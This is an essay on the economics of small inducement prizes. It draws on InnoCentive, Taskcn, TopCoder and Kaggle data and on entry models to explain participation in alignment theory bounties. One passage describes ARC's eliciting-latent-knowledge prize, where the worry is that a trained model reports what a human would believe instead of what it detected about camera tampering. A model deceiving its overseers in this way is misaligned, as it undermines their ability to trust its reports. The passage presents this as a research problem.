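# What small cash prizes attract, from innovation contests to alignment theory bounties

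## What are prize contests, and what is an alignment theory bounty?

In a prize contest, a sponsor publishes a problem and pays a reward to whoever solves it. The sponsor may be a government, a firm, a charity or one person. Economists call a reward that is announced in advance and paid only after success an inducement prize. In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude at sea. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) recounts that Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, held that only astronomy could supply the answer, but the solution came from a clockmaker, John Harrison. Most inducement prizes now are far smaller, and a small one is called a bounty. Chemical and drug companies have posted laboratory problems online for about $25,000, and people who work on the safety of artificial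 intelligence have offered a few thousand dollars for progress on a single theoretical question.

### Who pays when the work fails

Prizes and grants differ mainly in who bears the cost of failure. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economic research, calls prizes a "pull" mechanism because they pay for results, and research grants a "push" mechanism because they pay for inputs. A laboratory keeps its grant even if its experiments fail. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, note that the sponsor has no way to get the money back, so the sponsor carries the risk. An employer also carries the risk, because a salaried chemist earns the same in a month of failed experiments as in a month of good ones.

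With an inducement prize, the risk passes to the solvers, the people or teams who work on the problem. Schooner and Castellano's *Prizes! Innovating, Risk Shifting, and Avoiding Contracts and Grants* (2014) describes this as the risk of working for no pay, and adds that every winner leaves behind many disappointed contestants. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), from Challenge Works, an organisation that runs prizes for a living, lists low risk to the funder among the attractions of prizes. But the reward still has to cover failed efforts. Maurer and Scotchmer take the drug industry's own estimate that fewer than one in five development efforts produces a drug, and calculate that a reward paid only for successes must be at least five times the average cost of an effort. Refunding what solvers spend instead would not work well, because the sponsor cannot tell which spending was necessary.

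Future sponsors may also attract fewer entrants if people spend time and materials on a contest and win nothing. The contest researcher Philip Brookins raised this possibility at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), and suggested reimbursing a wider group of entrants for part of what they spent.

Awards for past work are a separate category, although people call them prizes too. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) calls them recognition prizes and includes the Nobel prizes and the US National Medal of Science among them. Nobody posts a problem beforehand, and someone other than the prize giver has usually funded the work. The distinction is not always clear. In 2002 Google announced a prize for a program that did "something interesting" with its library of web pages, so the reward was offered in advance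 but without a specific problem to solve.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the research on who enters prize contests uses records from four online platforms, which differ considerably in what entrants must do.

InnoCentive began in June 2001 as an offshoot of the drug company Eli Lilly. Firms brought it problems, most of which their own laboratories had tried and failed to solve, sometimes over several years. InnoCentive's staff helped each firm write a two- or three-page statement of the problem, with criteria for a solution, a deadline and an award, and then emailed it to everyone who had registered, which anybody could do. Jeppesen and Lakhani call this broadcast search, meaning that the sponsor publishes the problem to a large, unscreened audience and lets solvers select themselves. Entrants did not know who else was trying, and the firm judged the entries without knowing whose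 they were and could reject them all. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) reports that 58% of the problems required something that demonstrably worked, such as a chemical sample or a tested procedure. The other 42% asked only for a written theoretical solution, and these are the closest thing on any of the four platforms to an alignment theory bounty.

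TopCoder holds regular contests in which skilled programmers write algorithms. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 of these contests, which covered only 645 problems because TopCoder gives the same problem to several groups of competitors at once. The groups vary in size, so researchers can compare larger and smaller contests on the same problem. The site also rates participants on their past results, which can help a programmer's career. According to Xconomy's *TopCoder*, a 2009 profile of the company, first-place winners rarely took home more than $3,000 for software that went to clients such as AOL and ESPN.

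Taskcn, a Chinese site that opened in 2006, handles more modest work, such as logos, translations, business names and bits of code. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports average rewards of 137 yuan (about $20) for translations and 460 yuan (about $68) for building a website. By August 2010 the site had 2.9 million registered users, of whom 243,418 had ever won a reward. The paper treats Taskcn's tasks as all-pay contests, the economists' term for contests in which every entrant puts in effort but only winners receive money. Users can register for a task and then submit nothing, and the site does not filter out poor entries.

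Kaggle hosts data prediction contests. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017. A sponsor supplies data and a measure of accuracy, and entrants compete for the highest score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports 13.3 million registered users by May 2023. Many of them may never have competed, since Kaggle also offers courses, data and free computing. In April 2011, 889 people signed up on one day, compared with a recent average of 30 a day, an increase the paper links to a large contest, the Heritage Health Prize. A free Google course on generative AI brought more than 30,000 sign-ups in a single day in March 2025.

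### From readers to solutions

InnoCentive's records show how few people in a very large audience become entrants. Between June 2001 and January 2005, 26 firms posted 166 challenges there. Awards ranged from $2,000 to $105,000, with a mean of $29,689 and a median of $25,000. Jeppesen and Lakhani tracked the solvers from one stage to the next.

| Stage | People, all 166 challenges together | Average per challenge |
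|---|---|---|
| Registered with InnoCentive | up to 80,000 | – |
| Opened the full problem statement | 14,659 | 240.7 |
| Submitted a solution | 993 | 9.9 |
| Won an award | 59 (with 75 winning entries) | 0.45 winning entries |

About one in fifteen of the people who opened a problem submitted a solution, and about one in seventeen of those who submitted won. The firms accepted a solution to 49 of the 166 problems, so the solution rate (the share of posted problems for which the sponsor accepts an answer) was 29.5%.

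Challenges drew ten entrants on average, but the number varied widely. One drew 103 submissions and at least one drew none. The standard deviation, 14.2, is larger than the mean. Because the count cannot fall below zero, this suggests that a few popular challenges raised the average and that the typical one had fewer than ten entrants. Of the entrants who answered a survey, 65% held doctorates, and they had spent an average of 42.7 hours on a submission. At that rate, ten entrants would together spend more than 400 hours on a challenge. Sponsors paid nobody in seven out of ten challenges.

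The number of people an InnoCentive challenge attracted could fairly be given as 80,000, 241 or 10. The word "entrant" is best used only for someone who submits. Entries can outnumber entrants because one person can enter several contests. An average of 9.9 submitters over 166 challenges comes to roughly 1,640 entries, but these came from 993 people. Some entries are also invalid. InnoCentive's staff checked each submission against the stated requirements and forwarded only those that met them, whereas a Taskcn sponsor received everything. When a sponsor announces a hundred entries, all of them may be serious attempts, or only a dozen.

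Solutions should be counted separately from entries, because more entries do not always mean more solutions. In the breakdown by discipline in Lakhani and colleagues, sixteen problems in analytical chemistry drew an average of 13 submissions each, and the firms accepted a solution to only one. Three problems in toxicology drew about one submission each, and two were solved. Three problems are very few, but they show that a problem with few submissions can still be solved. Across all disciplines, solved problems averaged more submissions than unsolved ones, 16.8 against 7.0. That gap alone is not enough to show that the extra entries produced the solutions, since easier problems would tend to attract more entries and also be solved more often.

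The number of solutions also depends on the sponsor's acceptance standard, the minimum a submission must meet to qualify for any prize. A firm that needs a working chemical process will reject a clever but incomplete answer. Another sponsor might pay for it, and would then report a higher solution rate from the same entries.

### A bounty for alignment theory

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It includes both experiments on existing systems and general theoretical work on why a training method might produce a system with the wrong aims, and whether another method could reliably avoid this. An alignment theory bounty is a prize for conceptual or mathematical work on these theoretical questions. Entrants usually submit a written argument or a proof.

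The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, offered one in early 2022. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* concerns a problem called eliciting latent knowledge: how to train an AI model to answer simple questions honestly when the right answer is clear and the model has it. In ARC's standard example, a model has learned to predict what a camera will show, and someone disconnects the camera and sends convincing fake footage to the screen. The model's internal calculations may reflect the tampering even though a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. The person wants to ask the model whether anything has happened to the camera and get a true answer, but training rewards answers that look right to people. A model that predicts what a human viewer would believe and gives that as its answer can score as well in training as one that reports what it has actually detected.

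Entrants had to propose a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already published. ARC offered $5,000 for doing so, and up to $50,000 for a proposal that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. Entrants did not have to solve the whole problem. ARC warned that its rules were not fully precise and that the awards were at its discretion. By contrast, Williams gives the Wolfskehl prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a target that leaves little room for dispute. ARC also gave between $1,000 and $5,000 each to four people for proposals they had made before the contest opened. These were awards for past work, so a count of the contest's entrants should leave them out.

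### What counts as small, and what needs explaining

"Small" here means a top prize of roughly $100,000 or less. That includes nearly everything on InnoCentive, ARC's offer, and the typical US federal prize, which the Congressional Research Service puts at a median of $80,000 in the 2018 fiscal year, up from $34,500 in 2011. It excludes famous prizes such as the $1 million Netflix Prize for better film recommendations and the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. The range still runs from a $20 translation on Taskcn to a $100,000 synthesis on InnoCentive, and a finding about one may not apply to the other.

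Alignment theory bounties have a reputation for drawing few entrants, but some have drawn plenty, so the reputation needs checking before anyone explains it. Low entry would be surprising at first, because a theoretical question requires no laboratory, anyone with an internet connection can read it, and $50,000 is twice the median award on InnoCentive. Possible explanations include the time it takes to learn the background and the small number of people who have already done so. Whether a contest has few entries also depends on what it is compared with. Boudreau and colleagues report that 5,169 individuals and teams submitted entries for the Netflix Prize. Fifteen entries to an alignment bounty would be far fewer than that, but 50% more than the average InnoCentive challenge received from a mailing list of up to 80,000 scientists.

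## When is a small prize worth entering for?

A solver who is thinking of entering a contest can compare what an entry is likely to bring in with what it will cost. Entering is worthwhile if

(chance of winning × prize) + non-cash benefit ≥ entry cost.

Entering mostly takes time, which the solver could have spent on something else, such as paid work. The solver has to read the problem, learn whatever background it assumes, work on an answer and write it up. Laboratory problems add the cost of materials. The non-cash benefits of taking part can include enjoyment, practice and attention from a possible employer.

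Suppose a programmer thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of winning $5,000. Her winnings would average $500 per attempt. If an entry takes 20 hours and she values her time at $40 an hour, she puts in $800 worth of time, so she should enter only if the non-cash benefit is worth at least $300 to her. This assumes she does not mind risk. Someone who would rather have a certain $500 than a one-in-ten chance of $5,000 would need a larger prize.

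### How many entrants a prize supports

The programmer's chance of winning depends on how many other people enter, so the entry condition also limits the size of the contest. In the simplest case, all solvers are equally able, each faces the same entry cost c, anyone may enter, and nobody gets a non-cash benefit. The sponsor offers a single prize V and pays it with probability s, which is below one if the sponsor might reject every entry. With n entrants, each has a chance of s/n and expects to receive sV/n. While that amount is above c, one more solver can gain by entering, but each new entrant lowers it for everyone. Entry stops when sV/n equals c, which gives

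n = sV/c.

Doubling the prize or halving the entry cost doubles the number of entrants. A non-cash benefit b reduces the cost the prize has to cover, so the number of entrants becomes n = sV/(c − b). If b is as large as c, prize money no longer limits the number, because people would enter without a prize.

If a sponsor has an even chance of paying a $5,000 bounty, the entrants together can expect $2,500. How many people find it worth entering depends on how long the work takes and what their time is worth.

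| Hours per entry | Value of an hour | Entry cost | Entrants supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $25 | $1,000 | 2.5 |
| 40 | $50 | $2,000 | 1.25 |
| 150 | $25 | $3,750 | 0.67 |
| 150 | $50 | $7,500 | 0.33 |

A figure below one means that even a lone entrant would expect to lose money. In the last row, a lone entrant loses $5,000 on average, and would still lose $2,500 if the sponsor were certain to pay. The sponsor would have to offer $15,000 to attract one such person and $150,000 to attract ten. A $5,000 prize can therefore be a fair offer to a graduate student who already knows the subject but a poor one to a professional who would have to learn it first.

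These figures are averages, and a single contest can differ from them a lot. Levin and Smith (1994), who studied auctions, assumed that identical potential bidders each enter with some probability, so the number of entrants varies by chance and is sometimes zero. If many solvers decide independently and 2.5 of them enter on average, nobody enters about 8% of the time. One bounty without entries is therefore weak evidence that the prize was too small.

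The formula also assumes that entrants compete for one prize. Some sponsors instead pay the full amount for every acceptable entry, so a solver's chance of being paid does not fall as others join. The number of entrants is then limited only by how many people think their own chance is good enough.

### What an InnoCentive entry was worth

For InnoCentive, the number of entrants is known, so we can estimate what an average entry was worth. The 166 challenges drew about 1,640 submissions, and 49 were solved. If each solved problem paid the average award of $29,689, solvers earned about $1.45 million, or roughly $890 per submission. In the survey by Lakhani and colleagues, solvers reported spending an average of 39.9 hours per submission, so the average return was about $22 an hour.

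That figure assumes, among other things, that the solved problems carried awards of average size and that each paid out only one award. But the firms gave 75 awards, rewarding between two and five solvers in 29% of the solved cases. If all 75 winners received a full average award, the return rises to about $34 an hour.

The average number of hours is uncertain because individual answers ranged from 0.1 to 800. Winners reported an average of 74.1 hours and other entrants 35.7, and winners were twice as likely to answer the survey (68% against 34%). Weighting the two groups by their true numbers lowers the average to about 38 hours and raises the return to $23 an hour. Using the other published average, 42.7 hours, gives about $21 an hour. The number of awards affects the return more than either correction does. None of these returns accounts for the cost of materials for laboratory problems.

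An hour's work on InnoCentive brought in between $20 and $35 on average, before expenses. Solvers in rich countries could probably have earned more from paid work, since most of those surveyed had doctorates. But the solvers came from more than 150 countries, and in some of them $22 an hour is good pay. Only about one submission in 22 won anything, so a typical entrant earned nothing. People may have entered anyway because they could earn little elsewhere, because they overrated their chances or because they wanted something besides money. The average return doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

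### Unequal costs and larger crowds

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) drops the assumption that every solver faces the same cost. In its model, a sponsor invites people to search for something, such as a software flaw or the answer to an open scientific question. Each person knows only their own cost. Everyone who searches has the same chance of success, and if several succeed, the sponsor gives the prize to one of them at random.

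They prove that people enter only if their cost is below a cut-off. Inviting more people lowers the cut-off, because each searcher then expects more competition. In a very large crowd, only those with costs close to the minimum enter, and the expected number of entrants is again sV/c, where c is now the lowest cost anyone faces.

Publishing a problem more widely brings in fewer extra entrants than one might expect. In one example, scaled to a $5,000 prize, searchers' costs are spread evenly between $1,250 and $6,250, and each searcher has a 50% chance of success.

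| People invited | Average number who search | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 48% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 79% |

In this example, the chance of success stays just below 80% however many people the sponsor invites. If some people face no cost, or enjoy the work or want the reputation enough to offset it, success becomes almost certain as the crowd grows. InnoCentive's ten entrants from a mailing list of up to 80,000 fit the version with a minimum cost, though the number would also be low if most people on the list lacked the right expertise.

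A larger crowd can even make success less likely. In another example, almost everyone has a high cost and only a few have a low one. Inviting four people instead of two lowers the chance of success from 31.1% to 29.2%, because the extra competition discourages more searching than the extra people add. The loss is small, and Gersbach and colleagues show that it disappears when each searcher's chance of success is low enough, so the sponsor of a hard problem has little reason to worry about inviting too many people.

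### When effort is a bid

So far solvers have decided only whether to enter. In an all-pay contest they also decide how much work to do. Economists often model such a contest as an auction in which solvers bid effort and the losers don't get theirs back. In Liu and colleagues' version, each solver has an ability between 0 and 1, which other solvers cannot see. An entry of a given quality takes a solver of ability 0.5 twice as much effort as a solver of ability 1. Each solver picks the quality that best balances the effort required against the chance of winning.

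In one model of simultaneous contests, where nobody sees the other entries before submitting, a higher reward makes a solver more likely to enter only if the contest has an acceptance standard. Without one, a weak solver can always submit a low-effort entry and hope to win. If the sponsor doubles the prize, all solvers put in twice the effort and double the quality of their entries, but each has the same chance of winning as before, and the number of entrants stays the same. With an acceptance standard, even the weakest entrant must do enough work to meet it, and a larger prize makes that worthwhile for more people.

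For example, suppose two solvers have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an acceptable entry would cost a solver of ability 1 a quarter of the prize. A solver of ability 0.5 would have to spend half the prize and has a 50% chance of facing a weaker solver, who stays out. That solver just breaks even, and anyone less able stays out, so each solver enters with a probability of 50%. If the sponsor quadruples the prize and keeps the same standard, the break-even ability falls to 0.25 and the probability of entry rises to 75%. Raising the standard makes entry less likely, as Liu and colleagues also prove.

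Requiring entrants to prove a conjecture sets an acceptance standard of this kind, because a proof with a gap earns nothing. According to the model, a larger prize for a proof should attract more entrants, whereas a larger prize for the best essay on the same subject should bring better essays but no more of them. In practice, a larger essay prize would probably attract more entries too, because reading the rules and writing anything at all take time, which keeps people out much as a standard does. Liu and colleagues received more submissions when they offered more money in their experiment on Taskcn.

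*Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) models a site with many contests, where users first choose one and then compete in it. In this model, participation rises only logarithmically with the reward, so each equal gain in entrants requires multiplying the prize by the same factor. If raising a prize from $5,000 to $10,000 brings three more entrants, the next three require $20,000 and the three after that $40,000. Under n = sV/c, by contrast, doubling the prize doubles the number of entrants, because the cost of entering stays fixed. In an all-pay contest, a larger prize also leads people to work harder and can attract stronger competitors. The model fitted records from Taskcn better as DiPalantino and Vojnovic narrowed the data to more experienced users, perhaps because newcomers may not yet know which contests are worth entering.

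*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) reaches a result between these two for problems that people solve by trial and error. Each solver has a fixed cost of taking part and a further cost for every experiment. When n equal solvers compete for a prize V that the sponsor is sure to pay, each expects V/n from the prize and spends V(n − 1)/n² on experiments, which leaves V/n² to cover the fixed cost. Entry therefore stops when n² reaches V divided by the fixed cost. With a $5,000 prize and a fixed cost of $50, the limit is ten entrants, whereas dividing the prize by the fixed cost would give a hundred. A sponsor who wanted twenty would have to offer $20,000. Where solvers can vary their effort, sV/c is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the number of entrants that money alone can attract, unless c includes the extra work that competition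 leads them to do.

### Whether to limit the number of entrants

Competition also gives sponsors a reason to keep people out. In the trial-and-error model, two solvers competing for $5,000 spend $1,250 each on experiments, while ten spend $450 each. Before Terwiesch and Xu, several economists had concluded from this kind of reasoning that sponsors should limit entry, including Taylor (1995), Fullerton and McAfee in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1996), and Che and Gale (2003).

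As Boudreau and colleagues summarise the argument, a lone contestant has little reason to improve an entry, because there is nobody to beat. A second contestant provides that reason, but each further one reduces the others' chances of winning and so how much work is worth doing. In Taylor's model, contestants pay to enter and then decide whether to pay for a random draw that may produce a good innovation. If there are too many contestants, each has too little reason to pay for a draw. In the models of Che and Gale and of Fullerton and McAfee, the ideal number of contestants can be as low as two.

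Fullerton and McAfee calculate the cheapest way to buy a fixed amount of research. Each firm pays a fixed cost to take part and a further cost for each unit of research. The sponsor sells places in the contest at a price that recovers the profit a firm would otherwise expect. If the firms are equally efficient, the sponsor's total bill equals the cost of the research plus each firm's fixed cost. The research costs the same however many firms share it, so a third firm adds only its fixed cost to the bill. The result also holds for unequal firms, provided that the cost of the least efficient firm, relative to the average, does not fall as the sponsor admits more firms. Fullerton and McAfee also study how to auction the places so that the most efficient firms get them.

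This argument has limited force for a small bounty. Someone offering $5,000 for an answer to a theoretical question can hardly charge people to try. The calculation also treats an hour of one firm's research as a perfect substitute for an hour of another's, so it leaves out any benefit from trying different approaches.

Terwiesch and Xu reply that the right number of entrants depends on the problem and on what the sponsor wants. A sales manager who runs a contest among staff cares about everyone's sales. A research department would rather have one outstanding idea and a hundred bad ones than 101 good ones. When only the best entry matters, each additional entrant helps by making another independent attempt, which is called the parallel-path effect. The sponsor has to weigh this benefit against the effort lost from the other entrants, and the balance differs among three kinds of problem.

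In a trial-and-error problem, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, the goal is clear but nobody knows which route will work. As more solvers enter, each runs fewer experiments, but the total rises. With a $5,000 prize, two solvers spend $2,500 between them and ten spend $4,500, so the sponsor gets 80% more experiments for the same prize. For these problems, letting anyone enter is always best if the sponsor cares only about the best result.

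The same is true of what they call ideation problems, such as designing a new kind of ring binder. Solvers can't be sure what the sponsor will like, so more designs raise the chance that one will suit. Other problems, such as adapting a known manufacturing process to a new factory, depend mainly on expertise. A skilled and diligent solver can be fairly sure of the result, and extra competitors reduce effort more sharply. Free entry still benefits the sponsor if solvers differ enough in expertise, because a larger pool is likely to contain a better expert.

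If the sponsor cares only about the average quality of the entries, free entry is not best for any of the three. Where free entry is best, Terwiesch and Xu suggest that sponsors might pay part of the solvers' fixed costs. Evidence from TopCoder supports the general pattern. Boudreau and colleagues found that extra competitors reduced effort but improved the best result on the more uncertain problems.

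A hard theoretical question resembles the trial-and-error case because people can recognise a correct proof even if they didn't know how to find one. But attempts are independent in the model, whereas real entrants may all try the same obvious idea. If ten entrants do, the sponsor gains little from the last nine.

For many small bounties, the disagreement has no practical effect. A prize that supports 2.5 entrants is already close to the two that Fullerton and McAfee recommend. Restricting entry becomes worth considering when something other than money attracts many entrants, and the strongest reason to do it may then be the cost of judging. If a hundred people enter a $5,000 contest and an expert paid $50 an hour needs two hours to check each argument, judging costs $10,000.

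### Learning, overconfidence and other contests

The models assume that a solver starts from scratch in each contest, but someone who learns a subject can use that knowledge again. A person who spends 110 hours on the background and 40 on an entry will need only the 40 next time. A series of bounties on related questions may therefore attract people who would not find a single one worthwhile. Many InnoCentive winners already had part of what they needed. In Lakhani and colleagues' survey, 72.5% of them said their submission built at least partly on existing solutions, and 55% had drawn on their own earlier work.

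Unequal skill can reduce entry more than unequal costs do, particularly in a small field where people know one another. Suppose everyone expects a leading expert to enter the $5,000 bounty and to have an 80% chance of winning if the sponsor pays. Two other solvers would split the remaining 20%. If there is a 50% chance that the sponsor pays, each of them can expect $250 for $1,000 worth of work, so they stay out. Only the expert enters, whereas the formula for equal solvers gave 2.5 entrants.

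Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues review laboratory experiments on all-pay contests in which every player knows what the prize is worth to the others. In most of them, players at first bid more than the theory predicts, then bid less as they gain experience. Overbidding is not quite the same as entering too often, but overestimating one's chances could cause both. If solvers think their chances are twice as good as they are, the $5,000 bounty attracts five people instead of 2.5, and each earns $500 on average for $1,000 worth of work. A contest full of newcomers might draw more entrants than the formula predicts, and later contests might draw fewer once those people have lost a few times.

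Most of the models also treat a contest as the only one open. During the Taskcn experiment, users could choose among dozens or hundreds of tasks at any moment. Entering one contest means giving up whatever the solver could have expected from the best alternative, so the same prize will attract fewer people when a better one is open. For a researcher, the alternative may be a grant or a salary.

Finally, solvers in these models generally know how many others might compete and how likely the sponsor is to pay, but InnoCentive's solvers had to guess both. The solvers in the example of 40 hours' work at $25 an hour might put the chance of payment at 0.1 instead of 0.5 because they cannot tell what the sponsor would accept. The number of solvers that the $5,000 bounty supports would then fall from 2.5 to 0.5.

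## Do larger prizes or more prizes bring more entrants?

Lakhani and colleagues published a list of InnoCentive problems that includes two about making a thiabicyclo ethyl ester, an organic compound. One offered $90,000 for an efficient synthesis, and the other offered $2,000 for a written plan with references to published chemistry. The $2,000 problem almost certainly required far less work, so if it drew more entries, we would learn little about the effect of money.

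Sponsors tend to pay more for harder problems, and difficulty keeps people out. Across contests, larger prizes can therefore go with fewer entrants, even if raising the prize on any one problem would bring more. Yang and colleagues (2008), whose work Liu and colleagues review, encountered this problem on Taskcn, where rewards had only a low correlation with the number of submissions. Yang and colleagues also had people rate the skill required for a random sample of 157 tasks, and the better-paid tasks were rated as requiring more.

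Sponsors also copy one another's prize amounts, which leaves little variation to study. *A Hybrid Simulation Model for Open Software Development Processes* (2021) reports almost no correlation (−0.015) between the award and the number of registrants across 494 software tasks. However, 311 of those tasks offered the same $750 and drew from 2 to 72 registrants each, a spread that something other than the award must have caused.

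Researchers usually measure the effect of prize size by the elasticity of entry, the percentage change in entries that goes with a one percent change in the prize. In the simplest entry model the elasticity is 1, so doubling the prize doubles the number of entries. In the trial-and-error model it is 0.5, so doubling the prize brings 41% more entries. To estimate the elasticity properly, researchers need prizes that vary for reasons unrelated to the problem, and the surest way to get them is to set the prizes at random.

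### The Taskcn experiment

In June 2009, Liu and colleagues posted 148 tasks on Taskcn over 20 days and randomly assigned each a reward of 100 yuan (about $15) or 300 yuan (about $44). The lower reward was the site's median for such work, and the higher was at the 90th percentile. Of these tasks, 120 asked for an English translation of a Chinese text, either a graduate student's personal statement or a company's description of itself. The other 28 asked for small programs in JavaScript or Perl, such as a tool that rates password strength. Each task stayed open for a week and had one winner. The researchers opened a new account for every task so that users could not recognise the sponsor.

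The researchers also tested whether seeing a strong entry would put others off. Users on Taskcn could read earlier submissions unless the submitter had protected them. For two thirds of the translation tasks, the researchers posed as a user and posted an excellent translation early on.

| Average submissions per task | 100 yuan | 300 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, no planted entry: all | 27 | 35 |
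| Translation, no planted entry: valid | 4 | 6 |
| Translation, planted entry: all | 25 | 35 |
| Translation, planted entry: valid | 3 | 6 |
| Programming: all | 4 | 6 |
| Programming: valid | 3 | 5 |

The higher reward brought more submissions in every comparison. The differences in total submissions are unlikely to be due to chance (all p-values are below 0.04). For valid submissions, the result is very clear only for translations with a planted entry; the p-values for the other two comparisons are 0.094 and 0.051.

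Many of the submissions were invalid. Translation tasks received an average of 31 submissions each, but only about 5 were valid, meaning the user had neither run the text through translation software nor copied someone else's entry. Of 3,671 translations, 3,138 were invalid, most of them machine translations. Bilingual raters typically gave the machine translations 2 out of 7 and the valid ones 5. Eight tasks received no valid translation. The programming tasks drew only about 5 submissions each, but four out of five were valid, perhaps because in 2009 no software could write the program for the user.

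The higher reward also increased valid entries by a larger percentage than invalid ones. After adjusting for difficulty and posting date, Liu and colleagues estimate that it added 2.9 valid translations and 6.8 invalid ones per task. Given the totals, valid translations almost doubled, from about 3.0 to 5.9 per task, while invalid ones rose by only 30%, from about 22.8 to 29.5. The elasticities are roughly 0.6 for valid translations, 0.2 for invalid ones and 0.3 overall. Because the sample is small, the elasticity for valid translations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

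One likely reason for the difference is the effort required to enter. Pasting a text into translation software takes a minute or two, so $15 is enough to make it worth trying. Translating a personal statement by hand can take hours, and some people will do that for a chance at $44 but not at $15. A sponsor who counted every submission would see only 38% more entries after tripling the reward, and would miss the larger increase in entries worth reading.

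These elasticities may still overstate the effect of raising all prizes. Taskcn had been receiving about 12 new tasks a day, and the researchers added eight, half of them at the higher reward. Some users who chose a 300-yuan translation may have passed over a 100-yuan one. Each such switch adds an entrant to one group and removes one from the other, which widens the measured difference twice although nobody new has entered. If every sponsor tripled its reward, there would be no lower-paid tasks to draw people from.

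### Better entrants, not more effort

Valid translations for the higher reward were also better, by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. The best entry for each task improved by a similar amount, though that result is only weakly significant. People could be working harder when more money is at stake, or more capable people could be choosing the better-paid tasks.

Many users entered several tasks, so Liu and colleagues could compare the same person's work at both rewards. They found no detectable difference in quality. But the people who submitted valid translations for the better-paid tasks had higher average ability, judged by their work across the whole experiment, so the extra money had changed who entered. For the programming tasks, the differences in quality were too small to distinguish from chance.

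Users with a record of winning seem to have responded in the same way. Taskcn gave users one credit for every 100 yuan they won, and Liu and colleagues called users experienced if they already had at least one credit. Of the 949 people who submitted translations, 42 were experienced, compared with 22 of the 82 who submitted programs. In translation tasks without a planted entry, the median credit of those who submitted valid work averaged 0.45 at the higher reward and 0.05 at the lower one. This result is weak, and it is no longer statistically significant under two other measures of experience.

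The planted translations had almost no effect on the total number of submissions, but they reduced the number of valid ones by about 1.3 per task and lowered the quality of the remaining valid ones by 0.6 points. Capable users apparently saw that they would probably lose and went elsewhere, while people with machine translations kept submitting. A sponsor who shows early entries to everyone may therefore lose the entrants it most wants without seeing the total fall. InnoCentive avoided this problem by keeping entries secret.

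### Larger awards on InnoCentive

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 12,786 people who had opened a full problem statement on InnoCentive and found that a larger award went with a lower chance of submitting. Their estimate implies that doubling the award would go with a fall in the submission rate from 2.5%, the sample average, to about 1.9%. InnoCentive's awards were not set at random, so this correlation doesn't establish that larger awards discourage people from submitting.

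Jeppesen and Lakhani read the award as a sign of difficulty, and other figures from the platform support that reading. Larger awards were strongly correlated (0.68) with a requirement for laboratory work, and that requirement also made people less likely to submit. Their estimate allowed for the requirement, but laboratory problems can still differ greatly in difficulty. Eleven biochemistry problems offered $33,181 on average and drew about six submissions each, but none was solved. Seven biology problems offered an average of $14,571 and drew nine submissions each, and the firms accepted solutions to five. Nearly three quarters of the biochemistry problems required a working result, compared with 29% of the biology problems.

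The fall may be misleading for two further reasons. The estimate covers only people who had already opened the problem, and a large award may attract more readers who are only curious. If an award doubles the number of readers and the share who submit drops by a quarter, the number of entrants still rises by half. The sample also includes only the 320 entrants who answered a survey. They had worked on problems with smaller awards on average than entrants who did not answer ($18,429 against $23,526), so the estimate probably overstates how much large awards discouraged people from entering.

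Larger awards did not clearly lead to more solutions either. Among 132 of the problems, Lakhani and colleagues found no significant relation between award size and whether a firm accepted a solution. The estimate is negative, but its standard error is larger than the estimate itself, so the result is compatible with a modest effect in either direction. Their calculation also holds the number of submissions constant, so it would miss any benefit from larger awards attracting more submissions.

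In the InnoCentive records, firms offering $100,000 did not reliably attract more entrants than firms offering $15,000. But the records do not show how many entrants each firm would have had with a different award on the same problem, so they do not give a usable estimate of how entry responds to prize size.

### Can a prize be too large?

Liu, Hatton and colleagues (2021), in *Is a large award truly attractive to solvers?*, report that moderate awards drew the most entrants across 5,342 programming contests. The number of entrants rose with the award up to a point and then fell. The curve was steeper for harder tasks and for contests with more awards. They explain this pattern with expectancy-value theory, in which motivation depends on both how much people want a reward and how likely they think they are to get it.

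A large award might lower people's estimate of their chances by suggesting that the task is hard or that many others will compete. Expecting a crowd cannot explain the fall in entries by itself, because if that alone kept people away, there would be no crowd and entering would become attractive again. People have to expect something that remains true when few enter, such as a difficult task or a strong opponent. Archak (2010), also covered in Liu and colleagues' review of the Taskcn literature, found that highly rated TopCoder competitors tended to register early and that this deterred others. If large awards attract such competitors, a contest could draw fewer but better entrants.

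Task difficulty could also produce the curve without any such effect. If sponsors reserve their largest awards for the hardest tasks, those contests will draw few entrants for that reason alone. The study accounts for difficulty, but its measure probably misses some of what sponsors knew when they set the awards. The Taskcn experiment, in which the researchers set the rewards, found no decline between the median reward and the 90th percentile. It tested nothing higher, so an inverted U that peaks above $44 would fit both results.

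### Kaggle and bug bounties

The main difficulty in measuring how prize size affects entry on Kaggle is that the site has grown. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2020) describes how the organisers of a contest on predicting molecular properties compared five years of prize pools with the number of teams to estimate likely participation. But a prize offered late in that period would reach many more registered users than the same prize offered at the start.

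In an informal 2018 analysis of 144 Kaggle competitions with cash prizes, the elasticity of submissions with respect to prize size was 0.39 before any adjustments. It fell to 0.17 after allowing for the date of the deadline, the length of the competition and the daily limit on submissions. By the adjusted estimate, doubling the prize would bring roughly 12% more submissions (2^0.17 ≈ 1.125). The analyst put the increase at 17%, treating the elasticity as the effect of doubling.

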